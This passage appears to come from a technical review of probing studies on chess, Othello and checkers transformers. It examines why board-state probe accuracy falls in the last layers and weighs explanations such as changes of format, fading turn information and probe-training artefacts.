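In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar applied the logit lens to the 12-block chess network of Toshniwal and colleagues. They compared the scores at each layer with the final scores on the first 20 tokens of 1,000 human games. The median cosine similarity was 0.92 at layer 9. Earlier layers often identified several plausible moves, but the top choice typically emerged only in the last three layers.

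Davis and Sukthankar also sorted the attention heads by pattern. Of 37 heads with one of four regular patterns, such as attending to one player's past moves, 32 were in the first seven blocks and none were in the last two. This resembles the change in Othello. They could not determine what the last five blocks do, but suggest long-term strategy. Their games stop after ten plies, so all the positions are openings, which a network could partly memorise.

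The 12-block network of Davis and colleagues uses nearly the same notation, and its board accuracy peaks at layers 6 to 8 and then dips. If its predictions develop at a similar pace, the dip begins at about the layer where most of the scores have formed. Nobody has published layer-by-layer curves of both board accuracy and prediction development for the same chess network.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) offers only an analogy, because the chess network it studies doesn't learn from move lists. The network's ranking of moves at the middle layers had almost no correlation with its final ranking, and the correlation rose sharply only in the last layers. The network solved some chess puzzles at a middle layer but got them wrong at the end. This is a loss of move information, so it is evidence that late layers can override earlier results, but not that they remove the board state.

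#### Player ratings peak at the last layer

The clearest contrast within one network comes from Karvonen, who also probed the chess networks for the players' skill. The first probe predicted White's Elo rating, the standard scale for chess strength, between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, against 215 for a probe on a random network. The gap is small because most players in the data are rated between 1550 and 1900. Karvonen then switched to the simpler task of classifying players as below 1550 or above 2050.

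| Network | Best rating accuracy (%) | Same network with random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 blocks | 88.6 | 70.2 |
| 16 blocks | 90.5 | 69.3 |

Probes for player rating were most accurate at the final layer of the trained networks, whereas probes for board state peaked earlier. Karvonen hypothesizes that the network computes the board and a range of possible moves in parallel with an estimate of skill, and that this estimate influences move selection in the last layers. A 1500-rated player and a 2100-rated player may choose different moves in the same position, so the rating remains relevant until the network selects a move.

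The network does use the rating. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a "high skill" direction to the 16-block network raised its win rate against Stockfish's weakest setting from 16.7% to 43.2%. The edit worked best when applied to only the last five blocks. This supports the part of the hypothesis that the network uses the rating late, though Karvonen did not search every combination of layers.

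Rating probes also became more accurate with depth in random networks, which Karvonen calls peculiar, so some of the rise in trained networks may come from depth alone. But the best probe on a random network is about 20 points less accurate than the best on a trained one, so most of the signal comes from training.

#### Whether the network discards the board

In an online discussion of Karvonen's results, one commenter interpreted the peak in probe accuracy at layer 6 of 8 as a sign that the network discards some of the board state to predict the next move. The commenter found this unsurprising, since a network can predict well without representing every part of the board precisely. Another replied that the pattern is common because the final layers have to produce the prediction. They compared it to image classifiers, whose last layer is a poor source of general-purpose features because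 it is already being converted into a category label. They added that a network gains nothing by tracking aspects of the position that don't help its predictions.

The image-classifier comparison suggests that the network replaces the board state near the output, while the point about unhelpful aspects suggests that it keeps only part of it. Neither commenter measured what remains at the last layer. The briefly trained probes described earlier still classify 96.1% of squares correctly there, which leaves about 2.5 wrong squares per board compared with 1.2 at the peak. Some of the board therefore becomes harder to decode, but this result doesn't show that the network discards the board.

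Davis and colleagues found that chess sequences reaching the same position become more similar in later layers. Measured against the spread among unrelated positions, their excess similarity grew from 0.5 standard deviations at the embedding to 7.6 at layer 12. Similar predictions could produce this, but so could a vector that kept the whole board and dropped the moves that led to it.

A more informative comparison would use pairs of different boards with nearly identical predicted moves. If their vectors at layer 12 were as similar as those of identical boards, the layer would mostly encode predictions. If they were clearly less similar, the vectors would have to encode something about the position beyond the next move.

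### Selective keeping

Representing the squares that affect the next move clearly helps a network predict the next token, but it is less clear why the network would represent the other squares. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* separates the training signal for a feature into three parts. Direct learning comes from the prediction made at the same token. Pre-caching comes from predictions at later tokens, which can retrieve the feature through attention. Circuit sharing occurs because every token uses the same weights, so a computation that is useful at one token also runs at others.

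The paper applied this to an Othello network. It called a square useful at a given point if its contents affected the set of legal next moves, and useless otherwise. Linear probes read the useful squares better. The paper then estimated how much each part of the training signal had contributed to representing the squares, with these 95% confidence intervals in arbitrary units:

| Part of the signal | Useful squares | Useless squares |
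|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning helps only the useful squares, as expected. Pre-caching clearly helps only the useless ones, and circuit sharing helps both.

In an 8-block network, each block's attention reads the layer before it, so later tokens can retrieve a token's vector from layers 0 to 7 but not from layer 8. Pre-caching therefore gives the network no reason to keep anything at layer 8 for later tokens, and information about useless squares there depends on circuit sharing and whatever earlier layers left behind. This could produce a sudden drop in the last block, like the one the nonlinear probe found. This explanation is an inference from the paper's definitions, which the paper does not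 test against the late decline.

In the synthetic Othello model, a linear probe on relative labels still classifies 99.5% of squares correctly at layer 8. This is the main evidence that the network doesn't keep only the squares that affect the next legal moves. Many discs in a typical position have no such effect, so the probe would make far more errors if the network discarded them. Those squares may be somewhat harder to decode, but the network retains information about almost all of them.

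A chess model has more scope than an Othello model to keep only some of the board information in its late layers. At a full stop, it has to predict only the first character of White's move. Most of those characters are usually legal, so predicting a legal one requires little information about the board, although predicting the likely one requires more. Davis and colleagues found that the weights of a probe for piece type and colour together are close to the sum of the weights of separate probes for type and colour. Plotting the accuracy of the separate probes by layer would show whether the late decline affects type, colour, or both.

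Selective loss could also depend on how long a disc has kept its colour. Li and colleagues grouped squares by the number of moves since their contents last changed. For nonlinear probes with a moderate number of hidden units, accuracy was highest for squares that had changed neither very recently nor long ago. They interpret the low accuracy for recent changes as a delay in updating and the low accuracy for old ones as forgetting. They compared moves of the game, not layers, so this is not evidence about the late decline. Grouping squares the same way at layers 7 and 8 would show whether those that become harder to read are mostly ones that changed long ago.

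### Change of format

*MetaOthello* reports an experiment in which the last layer behaves differently from all the others. One of its networks learned both standard Othello and a copy of the game in which the tokens were shuffled among the squares. *MetaOthello* then fitted a single rotation of the 512-dimensional activation space, using activations from all layers together, to map the activations for a standard game to those for its shuffled copy.

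*MetaOthello* then ran the network on standard games, applied the rotation at one layer, and checked whether the network predicted the correct scrambled moves. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is a uniform guess, the score was −2.9 without the rotation. With it, the predictions were nearly perfect at every layer except layer 8.

After layer 8 only the output matrix remains, so the rotation would have to convert scores for one set of tokens directly into scores for the other. Its failure there suggests that the last block reorganises the vector around the output tokens instead of the board. More simply, the rotation may fit layer 8 badly because most of its training data came from other layers. Fitting a rotation to layer 8 alone would help distinguish these explanations.

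#### The board survives in one form and gets worse in another

The strongest evidence for a change of format comes from comparing two probes on the synthetic Othello model. In the last block, the error of Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe, which predicts absolute labels, rises from 1.7% to 4.6%, while Nanda and colleagues' linear probe, which predicts relative labels, is still wrong on only 0.5% of squares. The nonlinear probe must therefore have trouble with something it needs in addition to the relative board.

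A disc's colour depends on both its relative label and whose turn it is. A probe that decodes the label correctly but the turn incorrectly predicts the wrong colour. Empty squares are unaffected because they have no colour.

This gives a rough way to measure the problem. The extra error of the nonlinear probe over the linear one should be about 0.53q, where 0.53 is the average share of squares that hold a disc and q is how often the probe gets the side to move wrong. Subtracting the two published error rates at each layer gives:

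| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra error with absolute labels (points) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| Implied q (%) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The gap in error between the two research groups' probes shrinks slowly for six layers, hardly changes at layer 7, and then triples. The groups trained their probes in different ways, which could explain a steady gap but would not by itself explain why the gap suddenly widens at one layer.

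Decoding accuracy may fall near the output because information about whose turn it is weakens in the last block. This is an inference, based on where the network needs that information. Legal moves depend only on which discs are "mine" and "yours", so the network can predict them without representing whether "mine" means black. The heads that attend to one player's moves do need the turn to tell the players apart, but they are rare in the last two blocks, and there are no heads after block 8.

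A linear probe can easily read whose turn it is from the embedding. Each embedding vector is the sum of one of 59 position vectors and one of 60 move vectors. In a space of 512 dimensions, these 119 vectors are almost certain to be linearly independent, so a probe can give every odd position one value and every even position another, regardless of the move. Any loss in accuracy must come from what later blocks add.

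Training a linear probe at every layer to distinguish odd from even positions would directly test whether fading turn information explains the whole fall. If it does, the probe should be accurate through layer 7 and clearly worse at layer 8, perhaps wrong on about 8% of positions. If the probe's accuracy stays at 100%, the simplest form of this explanation is wrong, and the more likely cause is that a small hidden layer has difficulty combining the turn with the board.

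Two cheaper checks would also help:

- Look at the existing probe's errors at layer 8. A misread turn swaps black and white but never confuses a disc with an empty square, and it should affect many discs on the same board.
- Give the nonlinear probe the true side to move as an extra input. If its error falls to about 0.5%, the missing ingredient was the turn.

A second copy of the board in another linear form could also make the drop in accuracy harder to interpret. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* found no such copy at layer 6 after deleting the probe's directions, although the test has the weakness described earlier. Nobody has repeated the test at layer 8, where a change of format would matter most.

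### Probe artefacts

Experimenters usually train the probes for every layer with the same settings. Nanda and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01, and Karvonen used it with a rate of 0.001 for five passes through the data. AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, almost regardless of the gradient's size. If the activations are twice as large, each step changes the probe's output about twice as much, so the probe settles less precisely. Residual-stream vectors usually get longer with depth, so a learning rate that works for the middle layers may be too high for the last one.

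Probe accuracy also changes with depth in untrained networks. In random Othello networks, the linear probe's accuracy on absolute labels falls by about two percentage points from the first layer to the last. In the random checkers network described earlier, accuracy rises by about one point, and in Karvonen's random chess networks, accuracy at predicting player rating also rises. These changes are about as large as the late decline in chess, so a decline of a point or two needs a random network as a control.

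The 2.9-point fall in Othello is too abrupt for this kind of drift, since the same nonlinear probe loses only 0.2 points in the last block of a random network. The repeated training runs described earlier rule out chance as the cause, but the training recipe could still suit layer 8 poorly, because every run would share that problem.

Nonlinear probes on absolute labels are also unusually sensitive to how they are trained. *How High Is 0.6?* trained one on only 600 games and got 89.2% near layer 5, while Li and colleagues reported 97.6% at layer 5. With relative labels, the same shortage of data lowered a linear probe's accuracy by less than one point. A nonlinear probe on relative labels scored 98.5% in the same experiment, compared with 98.6% for the linear probe, so the sensitivity comes from having to work out the colour and not from the probe's hidden layer. If the board or the turn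 is even slightly noisier at layer 8, probes on absolute labels will therefore exaggerate the change.

Karvonen's rating probes are evidence that the drop in chess is not caused by the final vectors being hard to fit in general. That problem should reduce the accuracy of both kinds of probe, but the rating probes are most accurate at the final layer, where the board probes have already got worse. A training problem could still affect the board probe more, because it has to choose among 13 classes on each of 64 squares, while the rating probe only chooses between two.

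An experimenter could settle most of this without training a new game model by rescaling the activations at each layer to the same average and spread, choosing the learning rate separately for each layer, and training each probe until its loss stops falling. If accuracy still falls near the output, the decline comes from the network. Checking the loss on the training data would show whether a poor score comes from underfitting or from too few examples.

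### Predicting any legal move and predicting a human's move

The four explanations may not matter equally in every network, because the networks predict different things. In the synthetic Othello games, the ideal output depends only on the relative board and consists of whether each of 60 squares is a legal move. The last blocks have little else to compute, and probes can still decode the relative board almost perfectly there.

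A network trained on human games has to predict which legal move a person would choose. That choice depends on threats, plans, habits and the player's strength, so the last blocks may have to write much more into the vector. This fits the profiles described earlier, where board accuracy falls through the last four blocks of Li and colleagues' championship Othello model, and falls by about two points in Karvonen's 8-block chess network even with relative labels.

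This pattern favours replacement in networks that model human play. One problem is that the championship model was trained on too few games and tracks the board poorly at every layer. Karvonen reports that Nanda and colleagues tried their linear approach on it and got poor results. Changing the labels therefore doesn't fix decoding for this network as it does for the synthetic one, and fading turn information is unlikely to be its main problem.

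The checkers result from Joshi and colleagues also counts against human play as the cause of the late decline in probe accuracy. If human play were the cause, the network trained on human games should have had the larger decline, but the network trained on random games had it. This evidence is imperfect because the random-game network tracked the game badly. Both checkers networks and Karvonen's chess networks read their input one character at a time, so their declines may instead come from predicting a single character from a delimiter token.

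Researchers could separate the two causes of the decline by training two chess networks with the same design, notation and number of games, one on human games and one on random legal moves. Probing both at the same tokens with relative labels would show how much of the decline comes from modelling human choices. Probing each at both a delimiter and the last character of a move would show how much comes from the choice of token.
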